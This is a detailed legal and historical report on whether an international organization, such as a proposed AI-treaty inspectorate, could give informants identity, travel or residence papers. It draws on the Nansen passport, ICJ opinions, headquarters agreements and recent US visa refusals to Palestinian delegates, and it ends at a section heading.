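# Whether an international organization can give protected persons residence, identity or travel documents

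## What do identity papers, travel documents and residence each give a person?

Governments use identity papers to establish who a person is, travel documents to let that person cross borders, and residence permits to let a foreigner live in the country. States issue nearly all of these papers, and international organizations issue a few. An international organization is a body that states set up by treaty or a similar act and that has its own legal personality, such as the United Nations (UN) or the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN gives its officials a travel document. It is harder to say whether such an organization could issue these papers to an outsider who needs protection, and the answer depends on the type of paper.

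The outsider here is a reporter, a person who gives an inspectorate or a government information about a suspected treaty violation. Suppose an engineer discloses a hidden weapons programme, or one day tells an AI inspectorate, a proposed body that would verify agreements on AI, about a forbidden project. The engineer may have to leave within days, prove their identity to strangers and find somewhere safe to live, perhaps with a family. Their own government issued their passport, keeps their birth record and may want them back. The organization that received the information has at most some offices in a host state, the state where it has its seat or a branch. The host state decides who crosses its border, subject to its headquarters agreement with the organization.

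### What a passport bundles together

A passport has four functions. The photograph, name and date of birth identify the holder. The booklet is evidence of the holder's nationality. It contains a printed request, in many passports made in the name of a minister or head of state, that foreign officials let the holder pass. By issuing the passport, the state also promises to let the holder back in.

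*Travel documents*, a guide from IOM, the UN's migration agency, leaves the request for passage out of its definition and keeps the other three. That seems right, because the request binds nobody. It resembles the letters of safe passage that churches and local officials wrote for travellers before the First World War.

A person can hold a state's passport without being its national. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *The Power of Passports*, states generally accept a passport only as prima facie evidence of nationality, which other evidence can disprove. Panama issues "investment passports" to people who are not Panamanian, and Moluccans in the Netherlands can get ordinary Dutch passports without being Dutch citizens. International law does not stop a state from giving travel documents to foreigners, so a government other than a reporter's own could issue them to the reporter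 if it wanted to.

A travel document needs a government that will admit its holder. The U.S. Department of State's *Passport Requirements* (2009) reproduces a US legal definition of a passport as any travel document from a "competent authority" that shows the bearer's origin, identity and "nationality if any", and that is valid for admission to a foreign country. The bearer therefore doesn't need a nationality. Under the US rule in FindLaw's *Passport requirements*, several papers together can count as a passport, provided that a competent authority has documented the permission to enter a foreign country.

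The U.S. Department of State's *9 FAM 41.104 Notes* (2009), guidance for visa officers, defines the authority competent to issue a passport as an official whom the issuing country's government has authorized to do so. Under the same notes, officers must refuse the booklets of the World Service Authority because it is a private organization. Even if the personal details in a booklet are accurate, border officials do not admit its holder on the issuer's word.

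### Why other states ask who will take the holder back

Hailbronner (1997), in *Readmission Agreements and the Obligation on States under Public International Law*, derives a state's duty to take back its nationals from every other state's right to expel foreigners. If no state had to receive the expelled person, the right to expel would sometimes be useless in practice. The duty is therefore owed to the other state, and it holds whether or not the person wants to go home. A government that strips someone of nationality while they are abroad still has to readmit them, because the country that let them in relied on that duty.

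The US visa statute addresses the same concern by requiring a visitor's passport to authorize return to the country they came from, or entry to some other country, for at least six months beyond the initial period of stay (U.S. Department of State, *Documentation Requirements for Nonimmigrants*, 2008).

The Nansen passport of 1922, the first internationally agreed certificate for refugees, gave no right of return unless the issuing state added one. Under later agreements, the holder could return unless the state specified otherwise. The Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees explained in its *Preparatory Documents concerning the adoption of an Identity and Travel Document* (1946) that a document with no authorisation to return "loses a great deal of its value". When governments met to complete the Refugee Convention in July 1951, they asked a working group of six countries and the High Commissioner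 for Refugees to word the promise to readmit holders, according to a record published by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR (1951). Under the group's text, each state undertakes to readmit the holder "at any time" while the document is valid.

The return clause in a refugee's travel document, which promises that the holder can go back to the issuing state, apparently places little burden on that state. UNHCR's *Note on Travel Documents for Refugees* (1978) reports that countries offering study places wanted to know that the student could go back afterwards, and that refugees sometimes lost the place because of delays over the clause. Yet countries of resettlement very rarely used the clause to send anyone back. The clause was useful because it helped refugees get visas. Still, some governments refused to issue the documents because of the clause, or shortened the period it covered.

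A reporter is in a worse position than most travellers because the state with the clearest duty to take them back is the one they informed on. Sending them there may breach non-refoulement, the rule against sending a person to a place where they face persecution, torture or similar harm. The receiving country therefore cannot rely on the home state's duty to end the visit, however solid that duty is in law. It needs a third state's promise to admit the reporter, or it has to accept that the reporter may never leave.

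An international organization could print a promise to readmit the holder in a document it issues, but it would need territory to keep that promise. Organizations have premises rather than territory, except in the rare cases in which the UN has governed one. Hailbronner remarks that "human existence is only possible within the territory of a state". A state would therefore have to guarantee the readmission.

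### Visa, residence, asylum and nationality

Different authorities decide whether to give a person identity papers, travel documents and residence, and approval by one does not bind the others.

| Paper or status | What it gives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Travel document | A paper that identifies the holder at a frontier and can carry a visa | The issuing authority; each state then chooses whether to accept it, unless a treaty obliges it to |
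| Visa | Leave to travel to a country and ask for entry | The destination state, usually through a consulate |
| Residence | Legal permission to live in a territory | The authority that governs the territory |
| Asylum | Leave to stay, and a refusal to hand the person over | The state that gives the protection |
| Nationality | Membership of a state, with a right to enter it and a claim on its care abroad | That state, under its own law |

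An applicant for a residence permit often has to show a valid foreign passport, so a home government can threaten its emigrants' residence abroad by refusing to renew their passports. Belarus did this in 2023, when it stopped issuing passports at its embassies and consulates. Many Belarusians abroad could not go home for fear of persecution and could not stay legally where they were without valid documents. Poland, which had the power to grant both travel documents and residence, responded by making all Belarusian citizens eligible for a Polish "alien's passport". The Migration Policy Institute says this let them keep their Polish residence permits and travel, though to far fewer countries than Polish citizens can.

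Residence is also weaker than nationality. Hailbronner finds no general right of return for foreigners who once had permanent residence, and a long absence usually ends the permit. But a permit does commit the state that grants it. Under the Schengen countries' agreement with Poland, and under the European Union's model agreement of 1994, a state that has issued a valid visa or residence permit must take the foreigner back from a treaty partner where that person has no right to be. A government that gives a reporter a permit may therefore have to take that reporter back, which would explain why it would want to choose such people itself.

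Asylum seems to fit a reporter best, but a reporter may not qualify. The Refugee Convention covers people who fear persecution for their race, religion, nationality, membership of a social group or political opinion. A home government will probably describe the case as an ordinary prosecution for leaking secrets, and officials in the receiving state will have to decide whether to believe it. Non-refoulement, which restricts where a state may send someone, is a firmer protection. A United Nations introduction to the Convention calls it so fundamental that states may make no reservations to it. But it does not oblige a consulate to give a visa to an engineer who is still at home, and a state can obey the rule while leaving a person for years without a proper permit.

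### Why a name depends on a register

The United Nations defines legal identity as a person's basic characteristics, such as name, sex, and place and date of birth, which a civil registration authority confers by registering the birth and issuing a certificate. Civil registration is the compulsory, permanent recording of births, deaths and similar events. Passports and other papers build on this record. IOM's *Identity management* describes a chain in which a person needs a national identity to get a passport, a passport to get a visa, and proof of nationality and identity to get a residence permit.

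Under the UN definition, states have the primary responsibility for giving refugees proof of identity, but an "internationally recognized and mandated authority" may also administer it. An organization is probably better placed to supply this proof than travel documents or residence papers. However, the same set of definitions counts a credential as proof of legal identity only if national law recognizes it. A bank or school will accept the organization's card if the country's law requires it to.

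A reporter who only needs to prove their own name may get by with such a card, or with an old birth certificate. Getting papers in a new name is much harder. A Council of Europe survey of witness protection in three member states, with figures up to 1998, found that even these national programmes seldom changed identities. Only one of the three countries had a law for it, and fewer than one in ten protected witnesses there received a new identity. The decision was made at a high national level, and officials then had to write a full personal history and produce documents to match. In the other two countries, the authorities supplied only the most necessary papers. Voting rights, divorce and inheritance caused problems, and a registrar might refuse to enter something he knew to be false.

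All three countries relied more on a simpler measure, which was to mark the witness's entries in population and vehicle registers as secret so that clerks would refuse to answer questions about them. This also requires control of the registers. If an organization printed a new name on a card, an official who checked the name would find no birth entry, school record or tax file for it.

The survey is old, and new identities have since become harder to sustain. *Exposed*, a December 2025 opinion piece by Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, argues that face-matching tools can now connect a protected person to old graduation photographs, and that identity checks for banking and online payments exist to catch impersonation. His warning is an informed one, but he gives no count of exposed witnesses. A draft recommendation from the Council of Europe identifies the same risk.

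### One journey, step by step

Take a reporter who is a national of state A, has to change planes in state B, and hopes to live in state C.

1. Exit from A. State A decides, through its passport office and its border police. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but it allows restrictions that the law provides for and that national security requires, which is exactly what A will plead. The Law Library of Congress' *Recognition of Foreign Passports* (2021) lists cases in which the UN Human Rights Committee found a violation: a refusal of a passport without justification, and a confiscation after a relative faced accusations of a political crime. The committee can hear an individual complaint only if A has accepted the procedure, as 116 states had by 2021.

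2. Transit through B. State B decides whether to require a transit visa and whether to grant it. For recognized refugees the 1951 Convention helps: a state that is party to it must issue the transit visa once the refugee has a visa for the final destination, unless it has grounds that would justify refusing any foreigner.

3. Entry to C. C's consulate decides on the visa, and C's border officers decide on admission when the reporter arrives. IOM's *Facilitating pre-arrival through passport and visa management* describes a visa as leave to travel and to request permission to enter, so a refusal at the airport remains possible. C can also dispense with the passport. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) waives it for certain immigrants, among them stateless people and people whose opposition to Communism left them unable or unwilling to get one from their own country. Where no state will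 issue a paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross sometimes supplies one for a single one-way journey, as a last resort. C still has to let the holder in.

4. Permission to stay. C's immigration or asylum authority decides. A visitor's visa runs out, and the reporter then needs a residence permit, asylum or some other status under C's law.

5. Work and schooling. C's law decides what each status includes. Refugee status under the 1951 Convention brings access to the courts, to work and to primary education. A travel document brings none of these, whoever issued it.

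6. Later travel. If the reporter is a refugee staying lawfully in C, the Convention obliges C to issue a travel document unless compelling reasons of national security or public order stand in the way. In practice 26 percent of the parties to the refugee treaties issued no such documents as of 2019, by UNHCR's count, and 48 percent of the parties to the parallel convention issued none to stateless people. A reporter who is neither a refugee nor stateless depends on C's willingness to issue an alien's passport. Each further country then makes its own decision about a visa. If the reporter settles in one of them for good, the duty to issue refugee papers moves there too, and several European agreements put the change at two years of residence.

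C usually has to consent (step 3) before step 1 begins, because B will want to see C's visa first and A's border police may stop a traveller who has no visa for anywhere. A reporter in a hurry may not have time to wait for that consent. UNHCR met the same difficulty with individual refugees whom no country had accepted. According to a note in the records of AALCO, an Asian-African intergovernmental body for legal questions, attempts to settle such people often had little chance unless some country would shelter them for a while and give them a travel document once a permanent home had been found.

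## Where do an international organization's legal powers come from, and where do they stop?

A state needs nobody's permission to issue a passport, but an international organization must trace each of its powers to the treaty that created it, either to the treaty's words or to what the organization's job plainly requires. The first question is therefore whether the organization may issue a document at all, and only then whether border officials would accept it.

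### The case for implied powers

In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the UN could demand compensation from a government responsible for such an injury, as a state can when another state wrongs one of its citizens. Lawyers still start from the court's 1949 opinion, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*, when they argue about what international organizations can do.

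The Charter, the UN's founding treaty, had no clause on such claims. It did not even state that the UN had international personality, meaning that it could hold rights of its own and assert them against states. The Court inferred that it did, because the members had given the UN organs and special tasks, promised it every assistance, and agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Court reasoned that the UN could not do this work without rights of its own.

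Legal personality does not determine which rights an organization has. A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognizes, but the Court held that the UN's depend on the purposes and functions its members gave it, as stated or implied in the Charter and developed in practice.

The Court inferred from the UN's functions that it can bring claims for its agents. It reasoned roughly that the UN sends people into dangerous places, and they can do the job properly only if they can count on protection. An agent who had to rely on his own government might not stay independent of it, and a stateless agent would have no government to rely on. The UN must therefore have this power, called functional protection, because it has the powers that arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". It can bring a claim even against the agent's own country,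 because the claim rests on the agent's role, not his nationality. All the judges agreed that the UN could claim for damage to itself, but four would not let it claim for the damage to the victim.

A reporter could benefit if they qualify as an "agent". The Court read that term very broadly, to cover anyone, paid or unpaid, whom a UN organ has charged with carrying out one of its functions or helping to do so. An engineer who brings documents to an inspectorate unasked doesn't qualify, because nobody has charged them with anything. If the inspectorate sends the engineer back for more, the engineer may become an agent, but the home government also has a stronger argument that the engineer is a spy.

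Even for its own agents, an organization's functional protection is limited to bringing a claim after an injury, and only when a state has broken an obligation it owed to the organization. The Court left claims about a state's ordinary duties towards foreigners to the agent's national government. It left immediate protection to whatever state the agent is in, and it refused to treat the tie between the UN and its staff as a kind of nationality. The opinion is useful here mainly for its method of finding unwritten powers.

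Applied to travel papers, the method runs roughly as follows. Verification depends on informants, who won't talk unless they can get out and can't get out without papers, so an inspectorate may issue papers. Each step is plausible, but judges already disagreed in 1949 about how far an organization may extend its powers this way. Judge Hackworth, dissenting, would have allowed only those implied powers that are necessary for using a power the treaty expressly grants, while the majority looked to the UN's duties as a whole. On Hackworth's view, an inspectorate could issue papers to informants only if doing so were necessary for using an express power, such as a power to receive and protect them.

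### Why the World Health Organization got no answer

In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. A UN agency may ask the Court only about legal questions that arise within the scope of the agency's own activities. The Court decided that the WHO's question fell outside that scope and declined to answer it (International Court of Justice, 1996). The vote was 11 to 3, according to the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996).

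The Court went through the 22 functions in WHO's constitution and found none that depended on whether a hazardous act was legal. WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures. Those effects would be the same whether or not an attack was lawful.

WHO's best argument had much the same form as the argument for a reporter's paper. It argued that only prevention can deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, and that prevention requires clarity about the law, so seeking that clarity was part of its work. The Court replied that WHO could take only the preventive steps that fell within its listed functions. Under the "principle of speciality", states give an organization powers whose limits depend on the common interests they have entrusted to it. The UN system also divides subjects among its agencies, and WHO's subject was health. On the same day,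 the Court answered a similar request from the General Assembly, whose remit is far wider, so the obstacle was WHO's narrower remit rather than the question itself.

This hurts the reporter's case less than it first appears, because WHO could do all its work without knowing the law on nuclear weapons, whereas an inspectorate that cannot protect its sources will soon lose them. That need supports a power to protect people, but a passport is only one way to do so. If a friendly state can issue the document, it is hard to argue that the organization's own version is essential. UNHCR also already deals with refugees' papers, so a government could object that the inspectorate was doing another body's job. A certificate confirming the holder's identity, and that the inspectorate knows them, would be much easier to defend.

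Drafters can avoid most of this argument by writing the power into the founding treaty. If the treaty does not state the power, the Court accepts the organization's own practice as a guide to what the treaty means. An inspectorate that had issued such documents for years without protest from its members would have a stronger case than one that issued its first in an emergency.

### A valid paper that nobody has to accept

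If an international organization has the power to issue travel documents, its officials act within their mandate when they issue one. But whether a particular state must admit the holder depends on what that state has agreed to. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent.

In its 1949 opinion, the Court held that the UN could bring claims even against a non-member, as Israel then was, because the UN had "objective" personality. It reasoned that fifty states, the vast majority of the international community at the time, had created the organization. Under this holding, a non-member must answer for a wrong it has committed, but it does not have to honour a travel document. An AI inspectorate founded by a dozen states might not even be able to bring claims against non-members.

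A state that joins an organization accepts its constitution, but the constitution may not require members to accept documents the organization issues. The UN's travel document for its officials, the laissez-passer, works as well as it does because states promised in a separate convention to accept it. A treaty that authorized an inspectorate to issue travel documents would be of little use unless each party also undertook to accept them. It would probably also need a provision on who takes the holder back.

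### What "necessary" covers

Two articles of the Charter give the UN rights in its members' territory based on its functions. Article 104 gives it the legal capacity necessary for its functions and purposes. Article 105 gives it the privileges and immunities necessary for its purposes, and gives delegates and officials those they need to do their work independently. Lawyers call this standard functional necessity.

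The UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1946) defines the UN's legal capacity as the power to make contracts, own property and go to court. These are roughly the powers of a company, and they do not include giving anyone a nationality or a right to live somewhere. Officials and their dependent relatives are exempt from immigration restrictions, and so are delegates while on duty. Experts on mission, who do a task for the UN without being officials, are immune from arrest and from legal process over what they say and do on the mission, but they are not exempt from immigration rules. If the convention covered a reporter at all, it would probably be as an expert, which would leave the reporter least protected at the border, where reporters need help.

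The convention also grants officials their privileges in the UN's interest, not for their personal benefit. The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, must waive an official's immunity where it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. An informant wants lasting protection for personal reasons, but the organization no longer needs an informant who has told the inspectors everything. As a matter of policy, the organization still seems to have an interest in protecting that person, because future informants will watch what happens to this one. However, the convention limits an expert's privileges to the period of the mission, including its journeys, apart from a lasting immunity for words and acts in the course of the work.

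### The bargain in New York

The UN and the United States signed their headquarters agreement in June 1947. It gives the UN control and authority over the headquarters district in Manhattan, and the UN can make regulations there that override conflicting American law. Otherwise federal, state and city law applies inside the district, and American courts can hear cases about what happens there. The UN therefore cannot let someone settle in the district the way a country could on its own territory.

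Under section 9 of the UN Headquarters Agreement, American officers may not enter the headquarters district on duty without the Secretary-General's consent. In exchange, the UN must prevent the district from becoming a refuge for people who are avoiding arrest under American law or the service of court papers, or whom the United States wants to extradite. The extradition clause matters most here, because a home government that has charged a reporter with leaking secrets may well ask the United States to extradite the reporter.

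The agreement provides broader rights for travel. Section 11 forbids the American authorities to impede journeys to and from the district by delegates, officials, experts on mission, accredited journalists, representatives of the private organizations that the UN consults, and other people whom the UN invites on official business. Section 12 applies this rule regardless of relations between the governments concerned. Where these people need visas, section 13 requires the United States to issue them free and as promptly as possible. Congress acknowledged the duty in the U.S. Code's *United States responsibilities for employees of the United Nations*, finding that the country had agreed "to permit and to facilitate" entry and exit for people whom the UN employs or authorizes to do official business.

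So if the UN invited an engineer to testify, a treaty right would support the engineer's visa application, but that right would belong to the UN and cover only a visit. Outside these exceptions, the United States keeps full control over who may enter or live in the country.

### Vienna and The Hague

Founders of new international organizations often modeled their terms with a host on the UN's 1946 convention or its 1947 counterpart for the specialized agencies, according to the UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series* (1988). The UN Secretariat's *The Practice of the United Nations, the Specialized Agencies* (1967) describes the general privileges agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the same as the 1947 convention or close to it, with noted exceptions.

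In the IAEA's 1957 headquarters agreement, Austria recognizes the "extraterritoriality" of the seat, but the effect is modest. Austrian law still applies inside unless the agreement provides otherwise, and the IAEA must not let people use the seat as a refuge from arrest or extradition. The useful clause for someone who is not on the staff covers people whom the IAEA invites on official business. Austria must make their entry and stay easier and issue any visa promptly and free of charge, but the IAEA's Director General must give the Austrian government their names before they arrive. This is a formality for a visiting professor, but it puts a reporter's name in a government file while the reporter may still be within reach of the people they informed on.

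The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is perhaps the closer model for an AI inspectorate, since it inspects private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 grants delegates, the Director-General and the staff the privileges they need, and leaves the details to agreements with member states and the host country. It also requires each party to give OPCW inspectors entry papers valid for at least two years, but makes no such provision for informants. The headquarters agreement with the Netherlands mainly covers delegates, officials and experts, so an informant would have to qualify as an expert or come as a guest. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can give a visiting witness permission to live in the host country.

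### The Palestinian visas

Palestine is an observer at the UN, not a member, so its delegates fit best under the clause on invited persons, as the Secretary-General argued in the 1980s during an earlier dispute over the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). A reporter would rely on the same clause, so the recent dispute is a good test of it.

On 29 August 2025, shortly before the General Assembly met, the US State Department announced that it was denying and revoking visas for members of the PLO and the Palestinian Authority. It cited national security and accused them of failing to keep past commitments and undermining the prospects for peace (UN News, *UN backs Abbas video address after US visa refusal*, 2025). Mansour (2025), the Palestinian observer at the UN, wrote the same day to the chair of the committee that handles relations with the host country to ask for help getting the visas.

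American law supports the State Department. The Toda Peace Institute's critical analysis, *US bars Palestinian delegation*, acknowledges that the executive may refuse visas on security or foreign policy grounds, and that a doctrine of non-review protects consular refusals from challenge in court. The Palestinians therefore had no obvious remedy in an American court. But the United States cannot rely on these rules in a dispute with the UN, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty.

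The United States has a better argument: Congress attached a security reservation when it approved the headquarters agreement in 1947. The UN never accepted this reading. In 1953, its officials were willing to discuss controls on visitors whose visas confined them to the headquarters district and its immediate vicinity, but would not recognize a right to keep people out on security grounds (United Nations, 1953). They reasoned that if the United States could cancel the right of access on its own, it could cancel any other right in the agreement. The UN's position seems stronger, because Section 12 was meant to keep disputes between governments out of visa decisions, and a dispute over broken commitments in a peace process is one of these.

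The UN was legally in the right, but the Palestinian representatives still did not get visas. On 19 September 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Participation by the State of Palestine during the eightieth session* (2025) by 145 votes to 5, with 6 abstentions (United Nations, 2025). The resolution regretted the refusals, sought their immediate reversal, and allowed President Mahmoud Abbas to address the Assembly by recorded video. It did not call for arbitration, although section 21 of the headquarters agreement provides for a three-member tribunal, and the International Court of Justice held in 1988 that the United States must go to arbitration over the PLO's New York mission. When the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa that same year, the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him, which was harder to arrange than a video address.

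The State Department extended the visa refusals a year later, on 16 September 2026. This time its complaints included Palestinian legal action against Israel at two international courts, according to *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (Lee, 2026). The next day the Assembly again voted to allow Palestinian participation by video, by 152 to 3 with 4 abstentions (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly allows Abbas to participate in general debate via video*, 2026). A spokesperson for the European Union's diplomatic service urged the United States to reconsider in light of its obligations as host (EEAS, *UNGA81/Palestine*).

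In November 2026 Sudan complained to the Assembly's legal committee that the chairman of its ruling council had been unable to get a visa either. The American delegate replied that her government took its obligations seriously and kept its authority over matters outside them. This account comes from News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the UN's press coverage, so the wording deserves some caution. UN Press' *Speakers Question Host Country's Political Biases in Discharging Duties* records a similar complaint from delegates in 2022, that bilateral politics affected how the host country did its duty.

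These cases make the news, but the Toda analysis notes that Washington historically let even adversaries attend, with rare exceptions. An obscure witness from a country with which the host has no quarrel would therefore probably get in. A reporter who has informed on the host or one of its allies is in the same position as the Palestinians, but without 145 governments voting for them, and may not be able to risk a public debate. Video would let the inspectors take testimony without a visa, but it would not get the engineer out of their home country.

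## Who issued the Nansen passport, and what did it let the holder do?

The Nansen passport is probably the best-known case of an international body helping people to travel when no government would vouch for them. Under the Arrangement of 5 July 1922, the authorities of the country where a refugee lived issued this certificate. Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian explorer and diplomat who was the League of Nations' High Commissioner for Russian refugees, proposed its form and asked governments to accept it. People often say that the League, the UN's predecessor, issued it. The full title of the U.S. State Department's *Acceptance by the United States of certificates of identity*, a set of diplomatic letters from 1922 to 1924, contains the same mistake.

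The Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees reviewed all the interwar papers before drafting its own. It explained that "issue" in these agreements meant that officials of the state of residence handed over the document, and that state's sovereignty gave it legal value.

### Why governments kept the power to issue it

In late 1921 a series of Soviet decrees took away the citizenship of Russians who had fled abroad. Their host countries were in an economic slump and wanted them to leave. These countries could issue the refugees papers, but other governments mostly did not recognize those papers. In Vienna, Russians relied on the Spanish Legation for papers until Austria recognized the Soviet government in March 1922.

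*The Legal Status of Russian Refugees, 1921-1936*, a history of the negotiations, describes several solutions that officials and refugee lawyers discussed. Nansen could issue certificates on the League's authority, though everyone acknowledged that these would give no legal protection. Host states could issue passports for twelve months at a time. One of the Allied powers could issue protective passports, or governments could go on treating the old tsarist consulates as the refugees' representatives. The boldest idea, which apparently came from Nansen's own office, was to put Constantinople under League control. With territory of its own, the League could have promised readmission. Governments could have sent unwanted refugees there, and so might have admitted them more readily in the first place.

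The negotiations took about a year. Two conferences in Geneva in 1921 produced no common paper, and governments' replies to Nansen's proposal of March 1922 were too weak for the League's Council to act on. Relief organizations then asked him to call another conference, as France had suggested, and sixteen governments sent representatives to Geneva that July. The League's lawyers and the Russian lawyers had drafted a stronger document that included rights to move freely and to work, but France had these rights removed because they infringed too far on state sovereignty.

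### What a holder could do with the certificate

In 1925 the International Labour Organisation (ILO), which had taken over much of the refugee work, arranged for about 2,000 Russians to leave Bulgaria, mainly for France. Under the 1922 terms, a refugee would first apply to the Bulgarian authorities for a certificate. A French consul who was willing to admit the refugee could put a visa on the certificate, or accept it as proof of identity and issue a new paper for the crossing. Countries on the way would then grant transit visas, subject to their own rules. In France, the ordinary law on foreigners applied. If the refugee entered Russian territory, the certificate became void. Bulgaria did not have to take the refugee back unless its officials had written on the certificate that the refugee could return.

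The holder of a Nansen passport could use it to prove who they were, and a consul could stamp a visa on it. The consul could still refuse the visa, and the certificate gave no right to work or to stay anywhere.

The Intergovernmental Committee counted 53 countries that adopted the 1922 Arrangement, though 52 is a common figure. To join, a government only had to notify the League's Secretary-General. Germany did so without being a member of the League, which was important because it had several hundred thousand Russian refugees. Governments also had little to lose. Those with many refugees hoped that papers would help the refugees leave, and those that had recognized the Soviet Union could deal with its exiles through the League. *The Legal Status of Russian Refugees* attributes the wide adoption largely to how little the scheme limited state sovereignty, which seems right given what happened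 when later agreements required more of governments.

Even so, some governments avoided the few obligations they had accepted. Russian lawyers in Paris complained to the ILO in late 1925 that states were refusing certificates to people who had arrived after a fixed date, or giving them only to people who promised to leave. Some states demanded a statement from the Soviet embassy that the applicant was not a Soviet citizen, which was an absurd and possibly dangerous requirement for someone hiding from that government.

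The United States never recognized the certificate as a passport, but a Russian could get a visa without one. In October 1922 Poole, head of the State Department's Eastern European division, explained that applicants without a regular passport could declare their identity on an American form, and the visa was put on that form. A League-style certificate would provide additional evidence, "though not necessarily conclusive".

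How many people held Nansen passports is uncertain, because governments could not count the refugees. Hansson (1936), the acting president of the League's Nansen Office, put the number of refugees under the Office at no less than 700,000 in his *Special Report submitted to the Seventeenth Assembly of the League of Nations*, choosing the lowest figure whenever he was in doubt. France had estimated its Russian refugees at 200,000 to 250,000 in 1935, then gave a figure of 71,500 from the 1931 census. Hansson also drew on sales of the Nansen stamp, which refugees bought for five gold francs a year to support a resettlement fund. But the destitute did not have to buy the stamp, and some refugees put it on an identity card instead of a Nansen passport, so the number of passport holders cannot be worked out from stamp sales.

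### How the right of return got into the certificate

Many states would not put an entry visa on a certificate that gave no right of return. Governments fixed this in stages, first in agreements under the League and finally in the Refugee Convention of 1951. The table shows how many states accepted each of the main interwar agreements, according to the Intergovernmental Committee's study.

| Agreement | Refugees covered | Return to the issuing state | States |
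|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Russians | Only if the state wrote it on the certificate | 53 |
| 1924 | Armenians | The same, with a recommendation to grant it unless there were special reasons not to | 35 |
| 1926 | Russians and Armenians | Return visa as the general rule, with exceptions in special cases | 23 |
| 1928, on legal status | Russians and Armenians | New printed wording: valid for the return journey | 10, and the Saar Territory |
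| 1933 | Russians, Armenians and similar groups | A treaty right, with exceptions | 8 |
| 1938 | Refugees from Germany | A treaty right, which the state could limit in time | 3 |

Fewer states accepted the agreements as the obligations in them became stronger. Part of the decline has other causes, since the agreements covered different people, and nine states that did not sign the 1933 Convention, including the United States, declared that they applied its provisions anyway. The figures also depend on how states are counted. The League of Nations' *Arrangement of 12 May 1926 relating to the Issue of Identity Certificates* (1926) lists twenty states in which it came into force, but the list leaves out Britain and Canada, which signed it. Still, governments were apparently much more willing to accept a document that committed them to nothing than one that obliged them to take people back.

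Even the treaties of the 1930s did not fully secure the holder's right of return. The 1933 Convention contains no exception to this right, but the Intergovernmental Committee concluded that governments had kept one, because a specimen certificate from 1935 reserved "special provision to the contrary". The 1938 text allowed a state to shorten the period for return but not to cancel it. However, its specimen certificate had a similar reservation, which a government could read as permission to cancel the right altogether.

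A return clause answers a sincere worry about who will take the holder back, but it does not persuade a government that has other reasons for keeping refugees out, as Canada's refusal shows. The Canadian government objected that it could not send unwanted holders back, yet it still refused to recognize the certificates after Czechoslovakia, Romania, Poland and Greece eventually promised to readmit people for up to five years. It also required most refugees to bring 250 dollars and to travel directly from their country of birth or citizenship, which a Russian exile in Paris could hardly do. *The Legal Status of Russian Refugees* cites a historian who concludes that Canada did not want these refugees, and the evidence supports this.

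The certificate did not protect its holder from expulsion. The 1928 Arrangement recommended that governments avoid expelling refugees who could not lawfully enter a neighbouring country. The 1933 Convention made a version of this binding for refugees with permission to reside, except on grounds of national security or public order. In 1934 and 1935 the Nansen Office interceded with France for 1,596 of the perhaps 4,000 Russians facing expulsion. One Russian in Marseille, Boris M., went to prison nine times between 1932 and 1936 for vagrancy and for failing to obey an expulsion order. Jacques Rubinstein, a Russian lawyer who helped to shape these agreements, described such a person as caught between one state that orders them to leave and another that refuses them entry.

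### League representatives who did a consul's work

A Russian who wanted to marry or enrol at a university abroad often needed a consulate to confirm their civil status or their diplomas, and a refugee from the Soviet government could hardly ask a Soviet one. The League of Nations' *Arrangement of 30 June 1928 relating to the Legal Status* (1928) therefore recommended that the High Commissioner appoint representatives in as many countries as possible. They would:

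- certify a refugee's identity, family position and civil status;
- confirm that documents from the old country were valid under its earlier law;
- certify signatures, copies and translations;
- vouch for a refugee's character, past record and qualifications;
- recommend refugees to the authorities for visas, residence permits and school places.

This is a useful precedent for a reporter because an organization can do all of it without territory. But the representatives had to act in agreement with the government concerned, and they could not take on tasks that belonged exclusively to national authorities. Each government could also decide whether their certificates had any official character, so the certificates had only as much force as the host chose to give them, unlike a consul's certificate, which is backed by a state that other states already recognize.

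France and Belgium gave the system legal effect through a separate agreement, concluded on the same day as the 1928 Arrangement. Bulgaria and Yugoslavia adopted the system informally. The separate agreement probably mattered in France, where a high judicial body, the Commission supérieure de cassation, held that the Arrangement itself did not bind its signatories, partly because it contained only recommendations.

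Poland, by contrast, accepted everything except the article on the representatives, and Latvia entered a reservation to that article. Greece would accept only one representative, subject to its consent and with no deputies, and kept the right to end the arrangement at any time. None of these three is in the League's list of states that finally joined. *The Legal Status of Russian Refugees* also reports that Romania, Switzerland and Yugoslavia did not accept the High Commissioner's role, but those states recorded no such exception when they signed.

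There may have been an exception to the rule that only states issued Nansen passports. *Execution of Decisions Intergovernmental Conferences*, a catalogue entry for the League's files, describes an "Accord" of 30 June 1928, apparently the Franco-Belgian agreement. Under it, the High Commissioner's representative needed the approval of the country's foreign ministry and had authority to "deliver" Nansen passports and renew identity certificates. The French verb *délivrer* is the usual word for issuing a document, so the representatives may have issued some passports themselves, or they may only have handed over documents whose validity came from the state. Either way, they had this authority because the host government had agreed to it.

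Elsewhere, League representatives and refugee organizations often influenced who got a certificate. In some countries a refugee organization certified that the applicant was a genuine refugee, and in others the League's representative had to confirm this. Some governments issued the certificate on the representative's recommendation, while others relied on their own files. By 1936 the League's Nansen Office had just eighteen representatives and correspondents abroad, and some received only an allowance for their office.

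### People who still had a nationality

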